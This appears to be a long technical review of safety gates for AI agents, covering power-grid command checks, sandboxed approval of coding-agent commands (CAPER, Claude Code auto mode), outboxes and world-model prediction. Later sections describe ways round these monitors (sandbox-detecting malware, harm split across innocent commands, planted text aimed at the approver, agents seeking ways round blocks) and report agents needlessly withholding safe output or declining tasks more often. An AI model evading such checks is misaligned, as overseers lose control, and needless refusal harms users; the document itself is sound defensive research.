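Warnings are easier to judge if they come with reasons. For *Overview Report*, Greitzer (2011) interviewed dispatchers at a utility about what they needed after losing a piece of equipment. They wanted the displays to show the problem and the available remedies. For one type of alarm, they could find out which deductions had lowered a limit, but no display showed why the deductions had been made or what effect a possible remedy would have. Studying the situation and choosing a response could take 40% to 50% of the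 time allowed for fixing the violation.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) similarly argues that operators need to see the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation. In the three-line example, a better warning than "unsafe" would be "If a second line fails, the last one will carry 150 megawatts, but it is rated for 80." The operator can check this with mental arithmetic and might notice if the rating is wrong.

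An all-clear should come with reasons too. A result showing that the worst contingency would load a line to 94% of its rating gives the operator some idea of the remaining margin. If it also includes the study's assumption that every generator will control voltage as required, someone may remember the plant that didn't do so last week. Too much detail would be counterproductive, though, since the dispatchers in Greitzer's interviews also complained about displays full of irrelevant information.

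### Preparing for the tool to fail

An engineer can help when the simulation fails to solve a single contingency, but if the whole simulation stops working, operators need another way to assess the grid. Calhoun and Thiry suggest identifying offline tools, arranging help from neighbors, and setting a time limit, such as 10 or 15 minutes, after which staff must switch to the backup plan. Operators should practice the switch and know what they expect from each organization they call.

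The reliability coordinator's contingency analysis can serve as a backup, but the communication link to it may fail too. The utility also has to verify beforehand that the coordinator has the utility's complete network model and runs every contingency on the utility's list. Otherwise, the backup could report no problems when its model is missing some of the utility's lines.

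## Can a grid simulation stop an AI agent's unsafe command?

Researchers have built several gates that simulate an AI agent's grid command before releasing it. On test networks, they reliably stop unsafe commands when their grid model is accurate, but do so much less reliably when a line rating or a record is wrong.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers were checking the commands of untrusted controllers, a practice they call runtime assurance, long before language models existed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement. A primary controller, which may be a person or a program too complex to verify, decides what to do. A monitor watches the system, and a simpler backup controller takes over if the primary one is about to cause harm.

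In one example from May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, leveled the wings and pulled up.

The best-known version is the simplex architecture, which runs two controllers in parallel. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that one controller can use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks, while engineers build the other conservatively. The designer defines a safe region of states and, within it, a smaller recovery region from which the conservative controller can always keep the system safe. The recovery region has to be smaller because a system can be within its limits but already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two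 feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A grid that is within limits but not N-1 secure is in a similar position, except that the harm depends on a failure that may not happen.

Simplex designers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the backup can be a neural network.

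Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice afterward. The shield looks ahead, so it makes a car heading for a cliff brake long before the edge. The designer computes the shield from a simplified model of the environment, and the safety guarantee holds only if that model allows for everything the real environment might do.

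Simplex is still the basis for the runtime protection in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The paper aims to limit what a learned controller may do rather than verify the controller itself.

The grid gates below have a similar monitor but a weaker fallback. The F-16's fallback was a maneuver that made the aircraft safe, while a gate that blocks a grid command usually only alerts a human. That is fine if the command was to open a line for maintenance, but if a line is already overloaded, a relay may trip it while the human is still reading the alert.

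### Grid-Agent tries its plans on a copy

Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Grid-Agent*, built a system to repair a grid that is already outside its limits. A language model plans a combination of switching, battery use and cuts in demand. Other software carries out the plan on a copy of the network, using a power flow solver, and then checks the whole copy for violations, including new ones elsewhere. If the plan didn't help, the system restores the copy and the language model tries again. (Rafy classifies this as a language-model sandbox, but the predictions come from the numerical solver.)

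Four of the six language models Zhang and colleagues tested fixed every scenario, on networks of up to 69 buses. The two smallest models fixed 63% and 44%. The solver can reject bad plans, but a weak model may still fail to produce a good one. The tests used the solver's model of the network as the real network, so even the perfect scores don't show how well the system would work with wrong data. Zhang and colleagues call their work an exploration rather than something ready for use.

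Many grid agents now divide the work this way: a language model interprets the request and chooses the tools, a trusted solver does the calculations, and the result must pass a separate check before anyone sees it. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends this division. The paper's own agent for diagnosing contingencies repaired 17 of 39 cases.

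### TwinGridShield and its 421 unsafe proposals

Rafy's TwinGridShield (August 2026) applies the simple gate's rule to one command at a time, using a DC power flow on a snapshot of the grid. An agent can propose only four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a line or transformer, disconnecting a fraction of the demand at a bus, or doing nothing. A well-formed request to open one line can still overload another, so checking a command's form, such as whether the generator exists and the number is in range, isn't enough.

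Rafy tested this on a standard 14-bus network with five generators. The commands came from a randomized program, not a language model. In 500 of the 1,000 trials, the program imitated a manipulated agent, and it proposed an unsafe command in 421 of those 500 (about 84%).

| Check before execution | Unsafe proposals released, out of 421 |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Form of the command only | 421 |
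| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

TwinGridShield also let every safe command through. But this result was almost guaranteed, because Rafy had labeled the proposals safe or unsafe using the same DC power flow, snapshot and ratings as the gate, so the gate's decisions could differ from the labels only if the software had a bug. As Rafy acknowledges, the test shows that the program follows its rule but doesn't establish that the rule keeps a grid safe. The text filter's score also follows from the setup, since the generator imitated four styles of manipulation and the filter recognized two of them.

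Rafy's guarantee for the gate assumes that every command passes through it, that the equipment obeys only released commands, and that the model's predictions are exact.

A different system provides some evidence on the first two. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a control-room assistant that works on a model of the Greek transmission grid. Any action with side effects needs an operator's approval, given as a single-use token for that exact action. Software outside the language model checks the token. In 180 test runs that called for approval, across four language models, no such action ran without it. When the researchers switched off the approval check, all 45 requests in that test that called for approval went ahead without it.

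This check enforces permission but doesn't predict consequences, so it depends on the operator having good information. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, the assistant used the wrong data source or settings, and in three of those it simulated power flow for the wrong hour. An operator who didn't notice could approve an action based on correct results for the wrong hour.

### When the gate's numbers are wrong

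Rafy tested the third assumption by changing the true grid without updating the gate's figures. In one set of trials, the true demand at each bus differed from the gate's figure by a random amount in either direction, up to a maximum error. In the other, every true line rating was lower than the gate's figure by a fixed percentage.

| Size of error | Unsafe actions approved, demand wrong | Unsafe actions approved, true ratings lower |
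|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The three-line example shows why a wrong rating is harmful. When the lines carry 150 megawatts in total and one opens, the other two carry 75 each. The gate allows this if its data lists each line's rating as 80 megawatts. If the true rating is 20% lower, at 64 megawatts, both lines are loaded to 117% of their rating. The power flow calculation was correct, but the gate compared the result with the wrong limit.

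Errors in demand do less damage because they partly cancel out. Suppose the 150 megawatts all went to one customer, whose true demand could be anywhere within 20% of the estimate. The flow on each remaining line would exceed 80 megawatts about a third of the time. If nine equal customers shared the power and their errors were independent, the flow would exceed that level only about 4% of the time. On a real grid the errors may not be independent. A heat wave can push everyone's demand above the forecast at once, so 5.63% is probably too optimistic on such a day.

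The gate blocked no safe commands in either set of trials. In the ratings trials it could not have blocked any, because a flow within a line's true, lower rating is also within the higher rating the gate used. Rafy recommends a safety margin, but a gate that cut every rating by 20% would stop the 75-megawatt flow even on lines that could carry 80 megawatts.

These percentages aren't reliable estimates for a real utility. The 14-bus network doesn't come with suitable line ratings, so Rafy set each line's rating at 1.35 times its normal flow or 25 megawatts, whichever was higher. Wider margins would probably have meant fewer unsafe approvals.

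### What a DC check of one action misses

Even with perfect data, TwinGridShield would let the crew open its line at 150 megawatts, because it doesn't simulate the next failure. Rafy leaves that contingency analysis for future work, but it would be fast on such a small network. The gate takes about 0.18 milliseconds per command, so testing the loss of each of the 20 lines and transformers and each of the five generators would add less than 5 milliseconds. A real grid with thousands of contingencies would take longer, but operators already run that analysis every few minutes.

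The gate doesn't check voltage either. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) show how much this could matter. They asked a language model to choose up to three more lines to open after a utility had shut some down to prevent wildfires. On a 118-bus test network, the AC power flow found no solution for half of the model's plans. Training the model to imitate the best plans under the DC approximation reduced the failures to single digits, but not to zero.

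Some of these may be solver failures rather than grid failures. But the DC equations have a solution whenever the network is connected, so a gate that relies on them would never detect a real voltage collapse.

TwinGridShield's rule can also block helpful commands when a grid is already outside its limits. If a line is at 130% of its rating, the gate would block a command that brings it down to 110%, because the result is still outside the safe set. Grid-Agent avoids this by keeping changes that improve the situation. A practical gate would probably need both rules, one for normal operation and one for emergencies.

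### When the agent and the gate share the same wrong data

A wrong rating is especially hard to catch if the agent uses it too. The agent proposes an action that looks safe, and the gate approves it because it relies on the same wrong rating. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, calls this shared-evidence failure. A second check adds no confidence if it would make the same mistake as the first for the same reason. PJM compares its results with the line owner's separate analysis, which offers some protection as long as the two don't share a source.

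Xia studied a simulated local network of 123 buses with 26 solar installations. The operator had limited their output, and each request was to raise the limit for a few of them. Extra solar power raises the voltage nearby, which must stay at or below 105% of its nominal value. One model represented the true grid, and another represented the operator's records, to which Xia added errors. The simulated network was close to the voltage limit after each of the 1,654 requests, which made the test hard.

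The most dangerous innocent error was a wrong phase label. A local line has three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation connects to one of them. If the records name the wrong wire, the model predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. The table compares an ordinary gate, which uses an AC power flow and standard tests for bad data, with the gate Xia proposes.

| Error in the records or settings | Unsafe requests approved, ordinary gate | Unsafe requests approved, Xia's gate |
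|---|---|---|
| Solar unit recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| Voltage regulator's tap reported one step too low | 14% | 1% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |

Larger errors were easier to detect. When the records showed a switch in the wrong position, the bad-data tests raised an alarm, so the ordinary gate approved no unsafe requests. But it also blocked every safe request, and would keep doing so until someone corrected the records.

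### Independent meters and a small trial step

Xia's gate adds two checks after the ordinary one. It reads up to four customers' smart meters in the places where the request should raise the voltage most. These readings reach the utility separately from the data behind the state estimate. The gate approves the request only if, at each meter,

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ 105%

Suppose the state estimate puts the voltage at a house at 103% and the model predicts a rise of 1.5 points. The ordinary gate gets 104.5% and approves the request. If the gate replaces the estimate with a meter reading of 104%, it gets 105.5% and blocks the request. If the gate fed the reading into the state estimator instead, the estimator would weigh it against all the other inputs, and several wrong inputs could outweigh one good reading. But when an inverter's voltage control was off without the operator's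 knowledge, putting the readings into the estimator stopped slightly more unsafe requests than substituting them directly did.

The other check is a small trial step. The gate applies half of the requested change, or a quarter if half might be risky, then reads the meters again. If the model predicts that the full change will raise the voltage by 1.6 points, half the change should raise it by 0.8. A measured rise of 1.2 means the model underestimates the effect, and the gate applies no more of the change. A meter that always reads high by the same small amount doesn't affect this check, because the error cancels out when the gate subtracts one reading from the other.

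The meter check can detect a wrong starting voltage, and the trial step can detect a wrong prediction of the change. When the phase labels contained errors, the gate approved 28% of unsafe requests using only the meter check, 21% using only the trial step, and 12% using both.

Many of the remaining mistakes came from trial steps that were too small. Each reading has a random error of about 0.1%, so the difference between two readings has an error of about 0.14%. In the example above, the half step reveals a discrepancy of 0.4 points, which is unlikely to be chance, but a quarter step would reveal only 0.2 points, which could easily be noise. The meters also aren't fully independent, because the utility's records of which phase each meter is on can contain the same mistake.

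A trial step acts on the real grid, and in Xia's tests it pushed the voltage over the limit in 0.1% of the cases with phase-label errors. It also only works for changes that an operator can make gradually, such as raising a solar plant's output. A breaker is either open or closed, so an operator can't test opening a line this way.

Xia also tested both gates on deliberately corrupted data. The ordinary gate approved 95% of unsafe requests, while the new gate approved 3.1%, or 20% when the corruption was tailored to it.

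### The cost in false blocks

With correct data, Xia's gate blocked 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. All the safe requests in the test would have brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit, and most of the wrongly blocked ones would have brought it very close. The meter check alone blocked 56% of the safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. A plain safety margin did much worse, blocking 51% of safe requests when set at 0.5% and all of them at 1%.

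The gate could therefore save the extra checks for requests with little margin. More accurate meters would also help, since reducing their constant error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the meter check's false blocks from 36% to 9%. But on-demand meter readings take minutes, which is too slow for a dispatcher with a line about to trip.

### Claude agents with and without the gate

Xia's main results don't depend on who makes the request. In a further experiment, three of Anthropic's Claude models made the decisions and had tools to run the simulation and read the meters. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of runs, although no gate required it. Zhao and colleagues saw far less checking on office and household tasks.

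| Model | No gate | Checking procedure in the prompt | Xia's gate enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The table shows how many of 23 unsafe requests with phase-label errors ended in a voltage violation. The numbers are too small to rank the models, but they provide no evidence that written instructions reliably help. The agents were also cautious, and without a gate they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested in cases that were safe and had correct data.

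Xia then gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making the gate compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe cases for each model, they went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, and neither increase is statistically significant. Nearly all the violations came from actions the gate had approved. A compulsory check protects against an agent that would skip it, but these agents rarely did, so a more accurate check would have helped more.

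### Has anyone used such a gate on a live grid?

All of these results come from simulated networks. None of the papers on Grid-Agent, TwinGridShield, the Greek assistant or Xia's gate reports a trial in which an agent's commands reached real equipment. Mylonas and colleagues plan next to test their assistant with operators and to check whether the operators notice when it has used the wrong data.

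Grid companies don't seem to be in a hurry to let AI agents act alone. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists outage planning and forecasting among the possible uses of AI, but writes that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". PJM already uses an AI tool to review applications from new power plants, where a mistake can't trip a line.

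Record-keeping is another obstacle. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Each entry in TwinGridShield's log includes a code computed from the previous entry, so a later change to any entry can be detected. The log records the command, the decision and the reason, but only a digital fingerprint of the grid's state. To find out why the gate approved a bad command, investigators would also need saved copies of the grid snapshot and the line ratings it used.

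## What can be learned by running an AI agent's command in a sandbox first?

A power-grid gate has to calculate a command's result because nobody can copy the grid to try the command out. A computer can save a copy of a coding agent's files in under a second, so a gate can run the agent's command, look at what changed, and restore the saved copy if the change was harmful. This catches damage that the command's text doesn't reveal, but only if the damage stays on that computer.

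### One command, two projects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the command "make clean && make". A file in the project, called the Makefile, determines what "clean" does. In one project it deletes the build folder, which the second half of the command recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. Reading the command is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe.

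Many agents ask the user before they run a command, but users rarely refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and a later figure, from August 2026, is 97%. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence that people stop reading the prompts, since acceptance could also be high because most requests are safe. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Anthropic found that testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

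The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Even so, a gap this large helps explain why developers are automating approval. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Auto mode's classifier also judges text. It doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so instructions planted in a file can't influence it. It can read a script the agent wrote earlier in the session, because the script appears in the agent's own calls, but not the contents of a Makefile that was already in the project.

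### How CAPER tests a command

Wu and colleagues built a gate called CAPER that bases its decision on what the command does. The agent works in a container, a type of sandbox that in this case has no network connection. For each shell command, CAPER does the following:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records which files it reads or changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
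3. It condenses the recording into a short effects report, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output, and any reads of passwords or other credentials. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw recording.
4. A separate language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the effects report. It decides whether the effects are within what the user asked for.
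5. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try something safer.

In one test, an agent ran a script that came with the project and was supposed to check the software's dependencies. The script read a credentials file and tried to contact outside servers. The connections failed because the network was off. The attempts still appeared in the effects report, and the approver blocked the command.

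CAPER replaces the calculation f(x, a) in the gate's rule, f(x, a) ∈ S, with a real run on the agent's files, so there is no state estimate or transition model to be wrong about those files. The approver judges the same run that takes effect if approved, whereas a grid operator studies a switching action first and carries it out later. Deciding what belongs in S remains difficult. The approver reads the request to try to take the user's wishes into account, which no fixed list of limits can do.

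### Results on two benchmarks

The first benchmark, *SABER* (2026), places an agent in a project and gives it a legitimate request that can easily lead to harm, such as a leaked credential or a deleted database. Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that need only shell commands.

The second, YoloFS-Ext, is built from an existing set of tasks in which a tool does hidden damage. It has 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running a supplied tool. Both tasks have the same files, request and command, but in the dangerous one the tool also overwrites a source file.

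Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six existing systems. Five decide from text. The sixth, YoloFS, shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo anything harmful.

| Approval system | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
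| Four other text-based systems | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode result may not match how the product performs for users, because its classifier ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But CAPER's approver used the same model, which makes the comparison between the two methods fairer. When CAPER replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext.

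They also changed SABER's scoring rules after finding that the original ones counted some harmless commands as harmful. CAPER still had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next best system.

The YoloFS result shows why the gate needs a veto. The agent saw every file change, and it undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Only three of those 66 ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 tasks, and 33 of them ended in harm.

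Although CAPER had a lower harm rate, the agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with it, 48.6% compared with 57.4% with no approval system. The agent declined or stopped to ask the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. Each approval also took about three seconds.

### Observed and predicted effects

A gate could use a language model to predict what a command would do instead of running it. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext, keeping the same approver and changing only the evidence it received.

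| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The two lower harm rates correspond to four and eight tasks out of 102, a difference too small to show that prediction is safer. Chance can't explain the difference in false blocks, which is 63 twins against one.

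The predictor read the command and followed the files it mentioned, up to three levels deep. It couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin whose tool was compiled. But the approver also blocked 46% of the twins whose tool was a short, readable script. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. Even if the predictor finds nothing wrong, it may have missed something, so a cautious approver will block the command. The approver has much less reason for doubt if the command has already run and changed only three files in the deployment folder.

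The approver must still be able to judge the effects observed in the sandbox. When a weaker model was the approver, showing it these effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The level of detail in the effects report also matters. When the report left out the changed lines, an overwritten source file appeared only as a file whose size had changed, and harm with the stronger approver rose from 7.8% to 13.7%.

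The approver did better than CAPER when it saw only the command and its observed effects, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. In YoloFS-Ext, the user never wants the damaged file deleted or overwritten, so the conversation can only mislead the approver. In real work, a user might well want to delete source files, and the approver would have to read the request to know that.

### If one command in 1,000 is dangerous

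CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0% of their safe counterparts. But half the tasks in YoloFS-Ext were dangerous, and dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent proposes 100,000 commands, the gate blocks about 84 of the 100 dangerous ones and lets 16 through. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so only 84 of its 1,083 blocks, or about 8%, are correct. A gate that relied on predicted effects and blocked 61.8% of safe commands would stop more than 61,000 of them, which would make the agent almost useless.

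The 8% is a rough figure because CAPER's false-block rate is based on one blocked twin out of 102. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.2% to 5.3%, so the share of blocks that are correct could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

In Anthropic's own tests of auto mode, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls and caught 83% of the 52 overeager actions. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would be correct, which is somewhat higher than CAPER's figure. The higher figure doesn't mean that auto mode is more accurate, because the 10,000 calls were everyday work, while every safe twin involves running an unfamiliar tool.

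For the same reason, CAPER might block fewer than 1% of safe commands in everyday use, where many commands only list files or run familiar tests. But on SABER, it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% of them ended in harm when the agent had no approval system. Some blocks may have stopped risky steps that SABER doesn't count as harm, but many were probably unnecessary.

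False blocks matter less when an agent handles them than when a person does. A person who reviewed every block would see about 12 false alarms for each correct block, and might start dismissing them all. An agent can read the reason for a block and try another approach, so a false block usually leads to one retry. Auto mode works this way, and involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent might also look for a way around a correct block, so both systems include an instruction not to.

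### Effects that leave the sandbox

CAPER can restore files, but it can't undo a sent email, a payment or a change to a database on someone else's server. It prevents these by switching off the network during the test, so the test can't show what a command would do with a working connection.

Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to some sites, such as the registries from which agents download software packages. Downloads stay in the container and disappear if the gate restores the snapshot, but a request can also carry information out. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLOWSH* that fetching a public web address is usually harmless unless the address itself contains confidential data.

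FLOWSH, their system, deals with this by tracking what each command has read. Files and web pages carry labels that record who may see them and whether their source is trusted. If a command has read a confidential design document, FLOWSH won't let it send anything to a server that isn't allowed to receive that document, unless the user approves. FLOWSH holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, but it has to block forbidden network requests before they are sent. It applies fixed rules, so it doesn't need a language model to assess the effects.

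On office-style tasks, a permissive sandbox that had to ask for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety asked 5.8 times as often per completed task as FLOWSH did. The agent's task completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with FLOWSH.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, which restored the files only if a command failed. If a harmful command ran without an error, its changes would have remained, unless the command was on a list of banned commands. Yan also notes that a web request "cannot be 'un-sent'" and suggests following it with an action that compensates for it, such as shutting down a cloud server that the agent just started.

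Compensating for an action often doesn't fully undo it. A refund returns the money, but the customer still had an unexpected charge, and a second email doesn't make recipients forget the first. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an external change as reversible only if the system held it back first.

### Cordon's outbox

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds back an agent's external actions. While the agent works, its file changes go into a private copy that only the agent can read, and its emails, messages and calls to other services go into an outbox. The system also records which results the agent used to produce each file or message. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

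Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarizes the log, and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Before the message goes out, Cordon can trace the summary back to the log containing the key, even if the key no longer appears word for word.

Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows that Chen and colleagues constructed, while versions of existing defenses stopped it in 14. In these tests, a violation means breaking the rules that Cordon enforces, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, much like TwinGridShield's. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

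Holding a message back gives the gate time to inspect it but doesn't simulate what happens next. If the outbox contains a request to delete a cloud server, inspecting the request shows which server the agent chose but not which other services would fail without it. The method also suits messages better than requests whose answers the agent needs. An agent can keep working while its email is held, but it can't put a booking number in a report until it has made the booking.

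Cordon can't undo an action after releasing it, and it can't guarantee anything about tools whose effects it can't observe. Few systems offer even this limited protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

An approved action can also happen twice. If a payment request times out, the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) simulated cases where the first request was still on its way. Agents using the strongest models typically checked, found no payment, and tried again, and the action happened twice in 56% of runs.

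The usual remedy for duplicates is an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the service recognize a repeat and ignore it. When every service that Li simulated accepted such keys, duplicates across all the tests fell from 28% to 4%. Cordon gives each action in its outbox a key, but the key helps only if the receiving service supports it.

### Making snapshots fast

A gate that tests every command needs a snapshot for each one. CAPER takes about a third of a second to save a snapshot and about a second to restore it. Most of that work is unnecessary, because a single step changes little of the data. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that a coding agent's average step changed about 0.005% of the data in files and 12% of the data in memory.

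DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. It keeps the files in layers, and the agent can write only to the top one. To take a snapshot, it freezes that layer and puts an empty one above it. To restore a snapshot, it switches to an earlier set of layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy and starts a new program from it. The two share all their data until one of them changes something. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds and restoring about 2, compared with roughly 1,070 and 425 for E2B, a widely used sandbox, on the same tasks.

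A gate has to restore files and memory together. If it restores only the files, a running program may still hold in memory the contents of a file that no longer exists. CAPER restores only files, so a test server that the agent had running would need a restart after a blocked command.

Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that try many solutions and backtrack, not as a safety check. It would save CAPER little time, because the approver takes about 3.2 seconds per decision. Fast snapshots would help more in a gate that uses fixed rules. They could also let a system save every step with little overhead, in case someone later wants to undo it. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that does this with 1% overhead, compared with 20% for full snapshots.

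### Checking again before the changes take effect

CAPER assumes that nobody else changes the files while it decides. If several agents or people share them, a result can go out of date before the gate applies it, as E.ON's October study did. This already happens in commercial products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the user's approval didn't cover what the agent did, and in the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts behind it had changed.

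Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, show how a gate could detect an outdated result. Their system exists to save time. While the agent waits for one command to finish, the system guesses its next few commands and runs them early in separate copies. Before it uses one of those results, it checks four things:

- The agent has now asked for exactly this command.
- Every file that the command read is still the same version, and any file it looked for and didn't find is still missing.
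- The recorded output is intact.
- The recorded changes can still be applied to the current files.

In one run, the system checked a program file for errors ahead of time, and the agent then edited that file. The second test failed, so the system threw away the result and reran the check. In a sample of 4,010 such decisions, Yu and colleagues found no case where the system accepted a result it should have rejected. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies to try to make the system use outdated results, and it used none.

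TomasuLLM never runs a command early if its effects are irreversible or if the system can't trace everything the command reads. That makes the record less relevant to payments and messages, where a wrong approval is hardest to repair.

A gate could also check too much. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use the example of an agent that is about to publish a set of data that has passed its quality checks. Someone may add an audit note, which doesn't matter, or the data may fail a new quality check, which does. Both give the record a new version number. The researchers compared three rules for blocking an action after a change:

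| The gate blocks the action if | Harmless changes that caused a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| The record has a new version number | 80% |
| The stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% |

None of the three rules allowed an unsafe action when the danger was on the researchers' list. But the researchers also tried five dangers that the safety condition didn't mention, and the third rule missed them all, as any safe set would. Checking the version is probably better for a file edit that takes a second to test again. If each new check takes an hour, the narrower condition may be worth the risk.

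The database also has to check the condition and make the change in a single step. When Zheng and colleagues had the program check first and make the change afterward, and someone else's change landed in between, 45.5% of actions were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

### When a second run differs from the first

Some gates test a command on a copy and then run it again on the real system. The second run may differ from the first, even if nobody has changed the files, because a program can depend on the time, random numbers or the network. Suppose a script downloads a list of old files and deletes them. In a sandbox with no network, the download fails and the script deletes nothing, but on the real system it may delete the wrong files.

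CAPER avoids the second run by keeping the result of the first. But it tests each command once, and an agent may use the same tool many times. A tool could also cause damage later, for example by adding a command that runs the next time the computer starts. The approver has instructions to look for delayed damage and not to treat the absence of visible harm as proof of safety.

An attacker can use malicious software that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful there. They could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent, or plant text in a file, hoping it reaches the approver through the effects report. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and say that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER. Its harm rates of 6.7% and 7.8% therefore don't measure how well it resists such an attacker.

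## How well do language models predict an action's consequences?

A gate can test a command in a sandbox only if it can copy the system that the command will change. An agent that books a flight acts on the airline's servers, which the gate can't copy. A phone agent works in live apps, where one tap may complete a purchase. For actions like these, some gates use a world model, usually a language model, to predict the result. These gates catch many dangerous actions, but they also block a lot of harmless work, and the predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

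In 2023 Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early form of this idea. When an agent calls a tool, a language model writes a result the tool might have returned, so researchers can look for risky behavior without running the tool. Wu and colleagues point out that the emulated result is only the model's prediction, which may differ from what the tool's code does.

### SafePred and the Python version

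*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project. To get the code running, the agent may change the computer's system-wide Python version. The project then works, so a check of the immediate result would find nothing wrong. But the computer's package manager and other services that relied on the old version may break, and the repair can require reinstalling the operating system.

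SafePred tries to catch such delayed harm. For each action that the agent proposes, it gives a language model the following:

- a text description of the current screen, and the proposed action
- the user's task and the agent's current plan
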